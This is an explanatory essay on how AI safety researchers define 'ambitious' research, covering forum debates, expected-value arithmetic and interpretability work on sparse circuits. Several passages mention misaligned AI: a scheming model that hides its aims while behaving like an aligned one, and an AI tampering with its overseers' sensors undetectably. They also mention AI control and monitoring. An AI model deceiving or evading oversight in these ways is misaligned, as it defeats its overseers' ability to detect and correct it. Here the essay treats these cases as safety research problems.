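# What counts as ambitious AI safety research: the competing criteria and why researchers disagree

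## The word "ambitious" and what a definition of it must do

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its researchers and funders often say that it needs more "ambitious" research, but they have no agreed definition of the word.

In a short post dated 25 May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers discuss their work, Dan Braun wished that the median safety researcher were much more ambitious in choosing problems (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). Braun, who studies the inner workings of AI models, wrote that job and funding incentives work against this. He spent the rest of the post thanking people who had taken risks on ambitious directions that had not worked out, or had not yet done so. He had planned to attach a long list of such work but gave it up because he soon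 felt uncomfortable including some people's work and excluding others' without a more thorough analysis, which he did not think was worth doing.

Readers voted the post up to a score of 152, while no reply passed 24. But the post neither defined ambitious research nor listed examples, which can stand in for a definition, at least for a while. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that he could not tell what he thought of the praise without knowing which directions Braun was glad people had pursued. Adam Shai wrote that he was still unclear what people mean by ambitious research, and had no doubt that others would find his own examples pedestrian.

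### What safety researchers work on

Most AI systems of current interest are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical values. Training automatically adjusts these values, over and over, until the network's outputs score well. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour themselves, and nobody can simply read it off the values. Developers therefore have to get a network to pursue the right things, and then find out whether it does.

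Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues pose the problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" An agent here is a system that takes actions beyond giving answers.

Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds it with methods anything like today's. Many researchers are less certain but still uneasy. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, judged most current language models to be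 pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, but expected fixes to today's training methods to help for the next few generations of models.

These judgements explain much of the word's appeal. If present methods will probably not stretch far enough, then incremental research, which improves an existing method or applies it to a new case, may never arrive where it needs to. (It may also be exactly what the next few generations of models require, which is one reason the argument does not end there.)

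Researchers group their work into agendas, each with a shared problem, a shared method and an account of how success would reduce risk. Taylor et al. (2016) laid out an early agenda with eight research areas, some about specifying the right values for a machine and others about making its errors tolerable. Solutions had to still apply to systems far more capable than those that existed then. Two other agendas often come up in arguments about ambition. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, agency and optimisation are, and most of it could be done without neural networks.

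### From a machine's goal to a researcher's project

"Ambitious" came into this field as a description of what an AI system should learn. Christiano's 2015 essay, available on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes a spectrum of systems that infer what a person wants and then help them get it. At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing their goals after their death or, if humanity disappeared tomorrow, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Along the way it might take steps that the person would never have chosen. At the narrow end, it learns the person's immediate aims, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

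Christiano used "ambitious" as a description, not as praise. He thought the ambitious version had a natural theoretical appeal, but it requires knowing what people want even where they are unsure or contradict themselves, and extending the answer to unfamiliar questions such as which kinds of creatures to care about. He thought it was unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version looked tractable, but a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. A system that only helps with errands seems to offer no safe way to do so.

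Christiano defended the narrow version by arguing that it can achieve more than it appears to. People's everyday goals include staying in control of their AI systems and acquiring resources, and a machine could pursue those goals as cleverly as it can while leaving the deep questions to its users. A machine that understood short-term aims could also help people reason with fewer mistakes, and one could then define their values as whatever they would conclude after long reflection. People working with good assistants may also be able to form very sophisticated plans themselves. Christiano concluded that safety researchers had dismissed narrow value learning too quickly, and that it would probably make control much simpler even for superintelligent systems. On that view, the narrow version may be the more promising approach to controlling such systems, which is the problem that made the ambitious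 version attractive.

In autumn 2018, Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defined the idea more tightly, as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. (A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, higher for better.) Shah explained "ambitious" by comparison with imitation. A machine that copies people can at best match them, but one that has learned what people care about, and is better at bringing it about, can do better for them than they could themselves. He considered the idea assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data on how a person would act in any simulated environment with false memories of their life so far. One reader objected that a person with a different past would have different values, so even this data might not contain a single consistent utility function. Shah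 did not plan to address that problem. He told readers he would argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim.

A few months later, people were already using the label for something that researchers do. *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019) announced a reading group on Shah's series at the University of Cambridge in February 2019 and called ambitious value learning the "traditional" AI safety research agenda. By the time of Braun's post, people also spoke of "ambitious" interpretability, roughly the hope of understanding a network completely, in contrast to pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever partial understanding helps with a concrete safety task. Here "ambitious" describes the researchers' goal rather than the machine's, since the network they study may only predict the next word.

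Work can easily be ambitious in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose a researcher makes a small improvement to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from observed behaviour, hoping it will one day recover the whole of human values. The goal is ambitious in Christiano's sense, but the research is incremental. Now suppose someone works out how a machine could acquire a dependable concept of meaningful human control. Christiano would call that narrow value learning, though it might be as hard and as new as anything in the field. The early definitions are clear, but they are therefore no help in judging whether the median researcher is ambitious enough.

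### Reliability and validity

An operationalisation would help, meaning a rule that turns a vague word into something different people can check and count in the same way. For example, if "poverty" means an income below a stated line, statisticians can argue about where the line should be. Such a rule has to pass two tests.

Reliability is the test of whether two people who apply the rule to the same projects get the same answer. Simple percentages flatter a rule here, because most people who call for ambitious research also think it rare. Imagine two readers who each sort 100 projects and each pick out 10 as ambitious. If both picked at random they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, since the expected share of agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and nearly all of that comes from projects that neither picked. Now let them have five picks in common. They agree on those five and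 on the 85 that both rejected, which makes 90 per cent and sounds excellent, although half of each reader's list is missing from the other's. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is a middling result.

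A rule is valid if it captures what people meant by the word. Validity is the harder of the two tests, because a rule can only be checked against cases that speakers themselves regard as clear. It fails if it leaves out work they plainly had in mind or lets in work they plainly did not. "Alignment" shows the second kind of failure. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, a survey, finds no single accepted definition of the term and quotes a popular one from Christiano, that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The survey points out that, taken literally, this could cover the entire field of AI. People also mean different things by "ambitious", so a rule may be valid for one speaker's sense and useless for another's, and anyone who proposes a rule has to say whose sense it is meant to capture.

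A definition can easily pass one test by failing the other. If a project counts as ambitious whenever its written proposal contains the word, any two readers will agree perfectly. But this rule rewards self-promotion, and in ordinary usage the word doesn't always describe the research. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving promises "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" in 2026, which describes a way of giving money and leaves open what kind of research the money will buy. A different rule could count a project as ambitious when its success would transform the prospects for safe AI. That is much closer to what enthusiasts mean, but two experts with different views of how AI might go wrong will disagree about many projects.

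### Three claims that need a definition

Researchers have studied alignment for years without agreeing on what it is. "Ambitious" needs a more careful definition because people use it to make claims about quantity.

Checking the claim that too few people do ambitious work requires a count of ambitious researchers and a count of safety researchers, and neither is readily available. Jacob Pfau asked in the thread who the median safety researcher is. He suggested that it was probably someone new to the field, and perhaps new to research altogether, in which case he did not think this person should be much more ambitious. If the phrase meant the median hour of research, weighted by experience, he would likely agree with it. Braun answered that his opening sentence was "very much a finger to the wind" and that deciding who counts as a safety researcher "would be a post in itself." A median also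 requires a scale on which everybody can be ranked, and a rule that only sorts projects into ambitious and unambitious does not provide one. The median is an odd target too, because the share of researchers on very ambitious projects could double from 5 to 10 per cent without changing how ambitious the median researcher is.

The claim that too little money goes to ambitious research has the same problem, since the total depends on which grants one counts as ambitious. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving did answer Braun with a total, using his own test, which he called reasonable but not the only one. Even a firm total would not show whether money is what is scarce. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same funder, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years,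 but most of that money is waiting for a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. The funder has a reason to stress the shortage, since it is trying to hire grantmakers. But if the post is even partly right, some ambitious proposals go unfunded because nobody has had time to judge them, and new donors would not change that.

Shlegeris accepted the claim that incentives punish ambition for jobs, because many of them are at AI companies that push people towards the problems of the moment, but mostly rejected it for funding. Testing the claim would require comparing the pay and grant success of ambitious and incremental researchers of similar skill. Braun expected that Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety research. This comparison is a guess about one career, and it doesn't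 separate the effect of ambition on pay from the effect of the employer, since an incremental researcher at a small non-profit would also earn much more at a company.

A comparison like this works only if we first classify projects as ambitious or not, without considering their rewards. Braun said in a reply that his post had conflated people who give up money and credibility for research they believe in, whether ambitious or incremental, with people who aim to solve fundamental problems. If low pay helped qualify a project as ambitious, the claim about incentives would be true by definition, and salary data could not test it.

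## Ambition as aiming to solve a fundamental problem

Braun's clarified definition drops pay and counts researchers as ambitious if they try to solve fundamental problems whose solution would bring a step change in people's ability to control or guide AI. They don't have to be likely to succeed. Braun wrote in his original post that it might have been obvious to many others at the time that much of the work he wanted to celebrate would lead nowhere. He admired the people behind it anyway, unless their efforts were likely to do active harm.

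When Shlegeris pressed him for directions, Braun offered a "miscellaneous grab bag" of ambitious work that he thought had been worth the gamble: some mechanistic interpretability, deep learning theory, agent foundations, and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. Deep learning theory tries to explain mathematically why training a large neural network produces the behaviour it does. Byrnes starts from neuroscience, and his review of his own work in 2025, carried by the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*, covers how a system trained by reward could avoid becoming a ruthless optimiser and how human social instincts work in the brain. These topics are connected because people also learn from reward, and most still end up caring about others.

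Braun counts only some mechanistic interpretability as ambitious. Many researchers in the field use sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. The researchers hope each pattern will correspond to something a person can recognise. Braun would call it incremental to apply sparse autoencoders to a new problem or to try to improve them slightly. He still saw high value in narrow research and encouraged people, especially newcomers, to do it, as long as they noticed that they were doing it and knew why.

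Shlegeris largely agreed about which research counts as ambitious, at least for famous examples, but disagreed about how much it is worth. He agreed that the Alignment Research Center's work is ambitious and was glad that people had pursued it. He also appreciated that people had tried agent foundations in the past, but he was not excited about encouraging more of it, or more deep learning theory. He could think of no ambitious direction that he wished the community would reward more strongly, and he thought LessWrong readers were too credulous about new ones.

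### The case for looking at aims

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes the best case for judging research by what it aims at rather than what it produces. The post is a post-mortem on the field by a researcher who works on its theoretical side. Wentworth compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He says they work on easy problems instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given, because he thinks arguing for it properly would take hundreds of pages, and spends the post explaining how it could have come about.

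Wentworth's explanation begins with two invented graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice takes up eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see has been falsified. Bob takes up debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some toy results. In Wentworth's opinion, Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but Bob and his funders feel that he has, and they keep paying him. It is easier to see that Bob has produced something than to measure how much he has helped humanity survive. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

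Wentworth tells a similar story about companies. A chief executive wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has a theory that, if read loosely, allows racing. The executive adopts the more convenient theory, and the company's version of it soon becomes even more convenient.

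Selection explains only part of this, because newcomers also drift towards easy problems before anybody has had time to reward them. Wentworth's third character, Carol, is studying the same problem as Alice when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In extreme cases nobody would ever detect the tampering, so nobody could learn from it or train it away. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards by saying that she is making a simplifying assumption, that her work will give useful marginal progress, or that it is meant for near-term AI systems, which will then solve the rest.

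If something like this is right, output is a poor measure of ambition. Judging by output would favour Bob over Alice even if her problem were the only one that mattered. A definition based on aims at least takes her work into account.

However, Wentworth's characters are illustrations, and he does not count how many researchers resemble them. He also concedes that, on his own model, the easy problems might be the right ones. One commenter thought him massively overconfident about both research topics, because the theoretical objections to them are not proofs of impossibility. The commenter added that people often abandon an approach at its first apparent hurdle, so Alice may have quit too early. Another commenter said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had pioneered agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, which convinced many people that anything similar was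 doomed. That would also drive people away from hard problems, but funders' preference for tangible results would not be the cause.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. Student clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have brought in many undergraduates who in his view lack the technical background to see how to start on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. His proposal would succeed only if the field already knew which problems those people should work on.

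### Ngo, Shah and the value of small steps

In December 2025, Richard Ngo made a related complaint in the comments under Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which an interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete understanding for now. Ngo distrusted the team's habit of asking which work would have the most impact within about ten years. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

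Most of his comment concerned other parts of the field. He wrote that a generation of safety researchers had ended up with a "marginalist" mindset. He listed tests of what AI models can do, scenarios of the future, forecasting, alarming demonstrations, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and policy proposals such as California's bill SB-1047. He said whole swathes of the field were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment." Much of it seemed to him aimed at producing a persuasive memo to politicians. He thought many of the field's older figures had also given up on the ideal of fundamental scientific progress, but they at least remembered it. He worried that younger researchers would abandon it without ever having known it.

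Rohin Shah, whose definition of ambitious value learning came up earlier, wished that Ngo would acknowledge that some people expect marginal work to reduce risk substantially. Shah argued that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal work, so anyone who thinks they can succeed that way should generally lean towards it. He named several lines of work that could be what prevents a catastrophe, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. He said they might solve misalignment, though not necessarily in a way that anyone could know in advance.

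The history of science gives Shah some support. According to *Hack Away at the Edges*, an essay on approaching seemingly impossible problems, a breakthrough is usually the work of dozens of people who build on each other's ideas, take wrong turns and slowly close in on the solution until one of them reaches it. But the essay fits Ngo's position about as well, because those people are all taking small steps toward solving the same hard problem.

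When Shah questioned him, Ngo decided that "marginalist" had been the wrong word, because it combined things he objected to for different reasons. His list was about people who he thought had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were doing work whose benefits are mainly political. He put nearly all of Shah's examples in a second group, people trying to make models more aligned by engineering. He wanted more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success would be recognisable beforehand. Shah accepted the division but pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people, including academics, would call science.

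Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, was surprised to be on Ngo's list. He answered that his group does forecasting, which it makes no sense to call marginal or otherwise, and also draws up plans meant to solve approximately all the problems, which seemed "pretty ambitious" to him. Ngo repeated that he regretted the word but kept his view. In politics, he counts a project as ambitious only if it tries to change the system itself, not just get it to do something, and he named Dominic Cummings and Peter Thiel as central examples. Kokotajlo and Ngo both knew the work but classified it differently because they had different ideas of what the big problem in politics is.

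Ngo and Shah ultimately disagreed about whether engineering work helps at all. Ngo did not believe that everybody dies unless someone understands intelligence from first principles, and he put the chance of catastrophe below one half, which astonished Shah. But he claimed that people make robustly positive contributions only when they try to do something principled. He thought agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only parts of AI safety that met this standard. He could not tell whether many other things, including most governance work, were good, bad or neutral on average. Shah agreed that any part of the field has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but he still expected engineering work as a whole to reduce risk a good deal.

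Shah had a mathematical reason for finding Ngo's combination of views odd. He thinks that in complicated situations the chance of success tends to follow a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If *x* stands for everything that has been done to improve the odds, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and a small addition to *x* raises *p* by about p(1 − p) times that addition. At p = 0.5 this factor is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099, so the same piece of work is worth about 25 times less. Someone who expects near-certain disaster can therefore dismiss small improvements quite consistently, because on their view only a leap would help. For someone who thinks the odds are closer to even, there should be many useful things to do.

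The curve assumes that people can tell which actions increase *x*. Shah mentioned that one could reject this assumption, though he thought few people would really believe that nobody can recognise an improvement. Ngo's doubts about whether most safety work helps or harms come fairly close to that view. It is also unclear where the field is on the curve now, which depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Evan Hubinger (evhub), an Anthropic researcher whose work was also on Ngo's list, thinks alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo programme was, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, a famous question in the theory of computation. The comparison with Apollo is useful here because its engineers reached the Moon without needing new laws of physics.

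### An expected-value comparison

Braun described his disagreement with Shlegeris as being about the difference in expected value between ambitious and incremental projects, E(ambitious) − E(incremental), and guessed that his own estimate of it was larger. A project's expected value here is the reduction in risk it would bring if it worked, multiplied by its chance of working. Braun gave no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose an incremental project has an 80 per cent chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, say from 20 to 19.99 per cent, and an ambitious project has a 1 per cent chance of cutting it by 1 percentage point.

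Incremental: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 points

Ambitious: 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 points

The ambitious project has an expected value a quarter higher, even though it will almost certainly fail. If its chance of success were only 0.5 per cent, its expected value would fall to 0.005 points, well below that of the incremental project. The two are equal at 0.8 per cent, so the choice depends on whether a very small probability is above or below that figure.

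Probably no one can estimate such a probability well enough. Even a long track record would help little. Among 200 similar projects, we would expect two successes at a success rate of 1 per cent and one at 0.5 per cent, and luck could easily produce either number at either rate. The benefit of success is just as uncertain. Someone who thinks success would cut the risk by three percentage points, not one, will favour the ambitious project even at a 0.5 per cent chance (0.005 × 3 = 0.015), and no experiment available today would settle which estimate is right.

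The comparison also leaves out harm. Ngo's doubts about engineering work suggest that the incremental project could also raise the risk. If it has a 10 per cent chance of raising the risk by 0.08 points, the expected harm is 0.008 points, which exactly cancels the project's expected benefit. Ambitious projects can do harm too. Shlegeris thought that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, mainly because of what its researchers could have been doing instead.

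The case for ambition is slightly stronger for the field as a whole. If 100 independent projects each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. At 0.5 per cent each, it is still 39 per cent. In either case nearly all of the projects will fail, which is a good reason to thank the people who worked on the failed ones, as Braun set out to do. But the projects' chances are far from independent if the researchers share a mistaken assumption, and researchers who read the same forum and admire the same problems may well share a few.

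None of this arithmetic decides which projects are ambitious. It takes the labels for granted and asks what the projects are worth.

### Fundamental according to which theory?

Applying the definition requires deciding which problems are fundamental. *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, an essay about research in general, suggests one way to decide by distinguishing two kinds of problem. Some need many specialists and have many moving parts, but people basically understand them, and enough resources will reliably solve them. Others probably require a new paradigm, meaning a new set of basic concepts and methods, and nobody can be sure that any amount of money will be enough. By this standard, how fundamental a problem is would depend on how little people understand it, regardless of its importance. The standard works well for solved problems, but it is harder to apply to alignment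 because Ngo and Shah disagree about whether present methods will solve it with enough effort.

In a comment on Wentworth's follow-up post of February 2025, *so you want to make marginal progress*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that many fields have no big central problem that one technique could solve. In medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, he argued, most of the work is making small components slightly better. He gave improving today's AI models as another example, where the parts are mostly independent and their effects multiply. Ten improvements of 10 per cent each would then produce a gain of about 2.6 times, which starts to look like a step change even though nobody has solved a fundamental problem.

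Wentworth replied that fields basically always have big central problems, and that in Greenblatt's examples somebody has already solved them, so only the small pieces remain. This reply is hard to refute, because almost any field that progresses by small steps can be described as one whose central problem has already been solved.

A mechanical engineer who had moved into AI governance then drew on his experience in robotics. When a team designs a new surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out what the robot has to do, since even the best design will be wrong if the requirements are. Robotics as a whole looked to him more like a large collection of small advances, but in any period of about five years, one or a few big obstacles tend to hold the field back. At the time of writing, he thought they were mostly machine vision and batteries, and in earlier years they may have been processor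 speed, motors or gearboxes. Whether a field has a fundamental problem seems to depend partly on how broadly one looks at it.

The same is true of lists of such problems in AI safety. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) includes one and describes it as noncanonical and specific to one view of the field.

A mistaken theory can also keep researchers from recognizing a step change while it is happening. One commenter on Wentworth's post-mortem recalled that AI researchers long dismissed making language models bigger because it wasn't novel. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, was unpopular with many academics, and an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed. People who believed that understanding language required some missing ingredient saw this work as superficial, while the people doing it saw a route to general intelligence. Under Braun's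 definition, the first group would have called the work incremental and the second would have called it ambitious. The first group's answer would have been worse, even though its theory of what was fundamental was more respectable.

The commenter thought interpretability might now be in a similar position, either an early step towards something that works or a dead end. Wentworth agreed to a surprising extent. He did not think interpretability researchers were looking only where it was easy to look, and he thought that with about ten times as much time as the world seems to have, the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. His view is close to Braun's and far from Shlegeris's, though all three would call the same research interpretability.

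### What a researcher says the aim is

A more practical weakness of the definition is that researchers can state an ambitious aim without changing their work. Suppose two researchers run the same experiment with a sparse autoencoder. One writes that it finds slightly cleaner patterns than last year's version. The other reports the same result but adds that it is a step towards reading the minds of superintelligent machines. Readers who go by stated aims would call the first researcher's work incremental and the second's ambitious, even though the experiments are identical.

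Braun classes minor work on sparse autoencoders as incremental, although people often began that work with large hopes. The Google DeepMind team took it up because it might lead to an interpretable representation of any activity inside a network, then spent much of 2024 on it, partly on designs that reproduced the activity with less error. That hope was ambitious in Braun's sense, but much of the daily work was what he calls incremental. Braun evidently applies a stricter test in his examples than in his definition, since he considers both the stated aim and how far the work is from the problem it is supposed to solve.

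Wentworth's example of Carol shows why the stricter rule is needed. After she turns away from the sensor problem, she can sincerely keep describing her topic in the same words. A funder reading her proposal will then see a fundamental problem that a colleague won't find in her experiments.

One could repair the definition by calling a project ambitious if its complete success would solve a fundamental problem, or a part of one that the researcher can name. A slightly better autoencoder fails this test, however it is described in the proposal. An explanation of how reward can produce something other than a ruthless optimiser would pass, for anyone who thinks ruthless optimisers are the danger. The test makes ambition harder to claim, because researchers have to commit to a description of success that others can check against their work. Applying it still requires a theory of which problems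 are fundamental, and judges who can follow how the project would help solve them. It would also exclude the kind of research Ngo was defending, by people who are curious about something deep and cannot yet say what success would look like.

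## Ambition as complete understanding: the dispute in interpretability

Interpretability is the only part of AI safety where "ambitious" is the name of a programme. The programme's supporters have described what success would look like and how outsiders could check their progress, so the word is more likely to have a precise meaning here than elsewhere in the field.

The hope behind the programme predates its label. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) argued that understanding everything inside a network could help safety researchers claim that a model will never lie or manipulate people. Ordinary testing can't support that claim, because testers try only a sample of situations and the worst behaviour may come in one they didn't try. Olah proposed finding every feature of the network, meaning every pattern of internal activity that stands for something, and going through the list.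 A complete list would in some sense cover everything the network could do, including in situations it had not yet encountered. He called this highly speculative and saw a significant chance that it wouldn't work.

Olah also argued for starting with the smallest parts, because people who start from a hypothesis about the whole network easily fool themselves. For example, image-recognition networks usually contain a dog-head detector, with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes just before it. A researcher who looks for a dog-head detector at that earlier stage will seem to find one, because a snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well.

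Others doubted early on that the work was close to this goal. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant pointed out that existing explanations left out much of what makes models perform well, and concluded that the field was quite far from "ambitious success".

### Gao's case

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped found the field, came to consider its most ambitious vision probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thought such claims "greatly exaggerated". His December 2025 post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, states the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work and gives two main reasons for pursuing it even though less ambitious work produces results sooner.

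One reason is diagnosis, since a model that is scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them) may behave exactly like one that is not. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, but together the messages can mislead. A debugger that shows the program's inner state lets the programmer notice many wrong assumptions at once.

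The other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works can better tell which changes would break it, while those who only know that it seems to work have no idea when it will stop working. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that the people using them are hoping they last long enough.

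He also claims that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, even though nobody has defined full understanding precisely. He argues that researchers who try to make AI more capable can't define general intelligence precisely either, but have still advanced very fast by improving scores on imperfect tests.

### Testing an explanation by substitution

Gao proposes one measure for features and another for circuits, the groups of connected parts that together produce a behaviour.

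To test a feature, a researcher first writes down when it should be active, for example "inside text that began with a double quotation mark". Someone who has only this description then predicts how active the feature will be at each point in a new text. The researcher runs the model again with the predicted values in place of the real ones. If the model performs as well as before, the description has captured what the rest of the network was using. A drop in performance means the description has left something out, even if it sounds sensible.

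To test a circuit, the researcher chooses a behaviour, identifies the parts of the network that supposedly produce it, and disables everything else. Researchers usually disable a part by mean ablation, which holds its activity at its average value so that it no longer carries information about the current text. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient to produce it. The researcher then restores the other parts and disables only the circuit. If the behaviour collapses, the circuit is also necessary.

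Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, replaces a part's activity with values it took on other texts instead of a constant average. If the part is irrelevant, the swap should not affect the model's behavior. The method also tests claims about what a part represents. If a researcher claims that a neuron's activity above some level means "this variable holds text", then swapping one value above that level for another should not affect the model's behavior either.

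Gao admits that the strongest measures anyone can devise give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero". He reasonably takes this as a sign that there is plenty left to measure, but a test that every technique fails completely can't show which of them is better. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests and gradually tighten them. Gao thinks this discourages researchers from using harder tests, because a result that passes one can look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier test. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

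### The sparse circuits

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with a 2022 study of how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. The circuit identified in that study contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out the network's other main type of component. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

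The newer circuits come from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network or take part in many unrelated computations.

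The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of model parts, that could keep the average loss down to 0.15 with every other part's activation fixed at its mean. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86 per cent.) The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

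One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that second signal determines which mark the model writes.

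Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It produces a signal at each opening bracket and averages that signal over all the text so far. If the average is above a threshold, the model writes two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues inferred that this method should fail on long lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens (the units of text a model reads) give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Two among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should wrongly write just one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

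The bracket result is probably the best support for Gao's claim that understanding carries over, because the researchers worked out a failure by studying one network's internals and then found the same failure in networks of a different kind. But those networks were also small and did the same simple task. In an early experiment on a more direct link, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned a translation between their internal activity. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark.

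The comparison with 2022 is uneven because the earlier researchers explained a model that already existed, while Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges the difference but guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models. His team chose the three circuits it worked through by hand, at about a day each, because they looked simple, and none fully meets the standards of causal scrubbing. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to train a leading model this way. Gao's nearer goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and researchers might learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2.

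Commenting on leogao (2025), the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, because the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues raise the same worry in their paper. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need AI to read them, and they allow that capable models might do some things in ways that have no simple description.

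### Small circuits that give the wrong explanation

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained small sparse models on children's stories and mostly confirmed the main result, finding circuits that were usually smaller than those in a dense model and looked understandable. He then checked whether the circuits described what the models were doing.

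He invented a nonsensical task that no model would be expected to have learned, in which the right next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. A network has so many parts that, by disabling almost all of them, an algorithm can apparently build a circuit for a behaviour the network never had.

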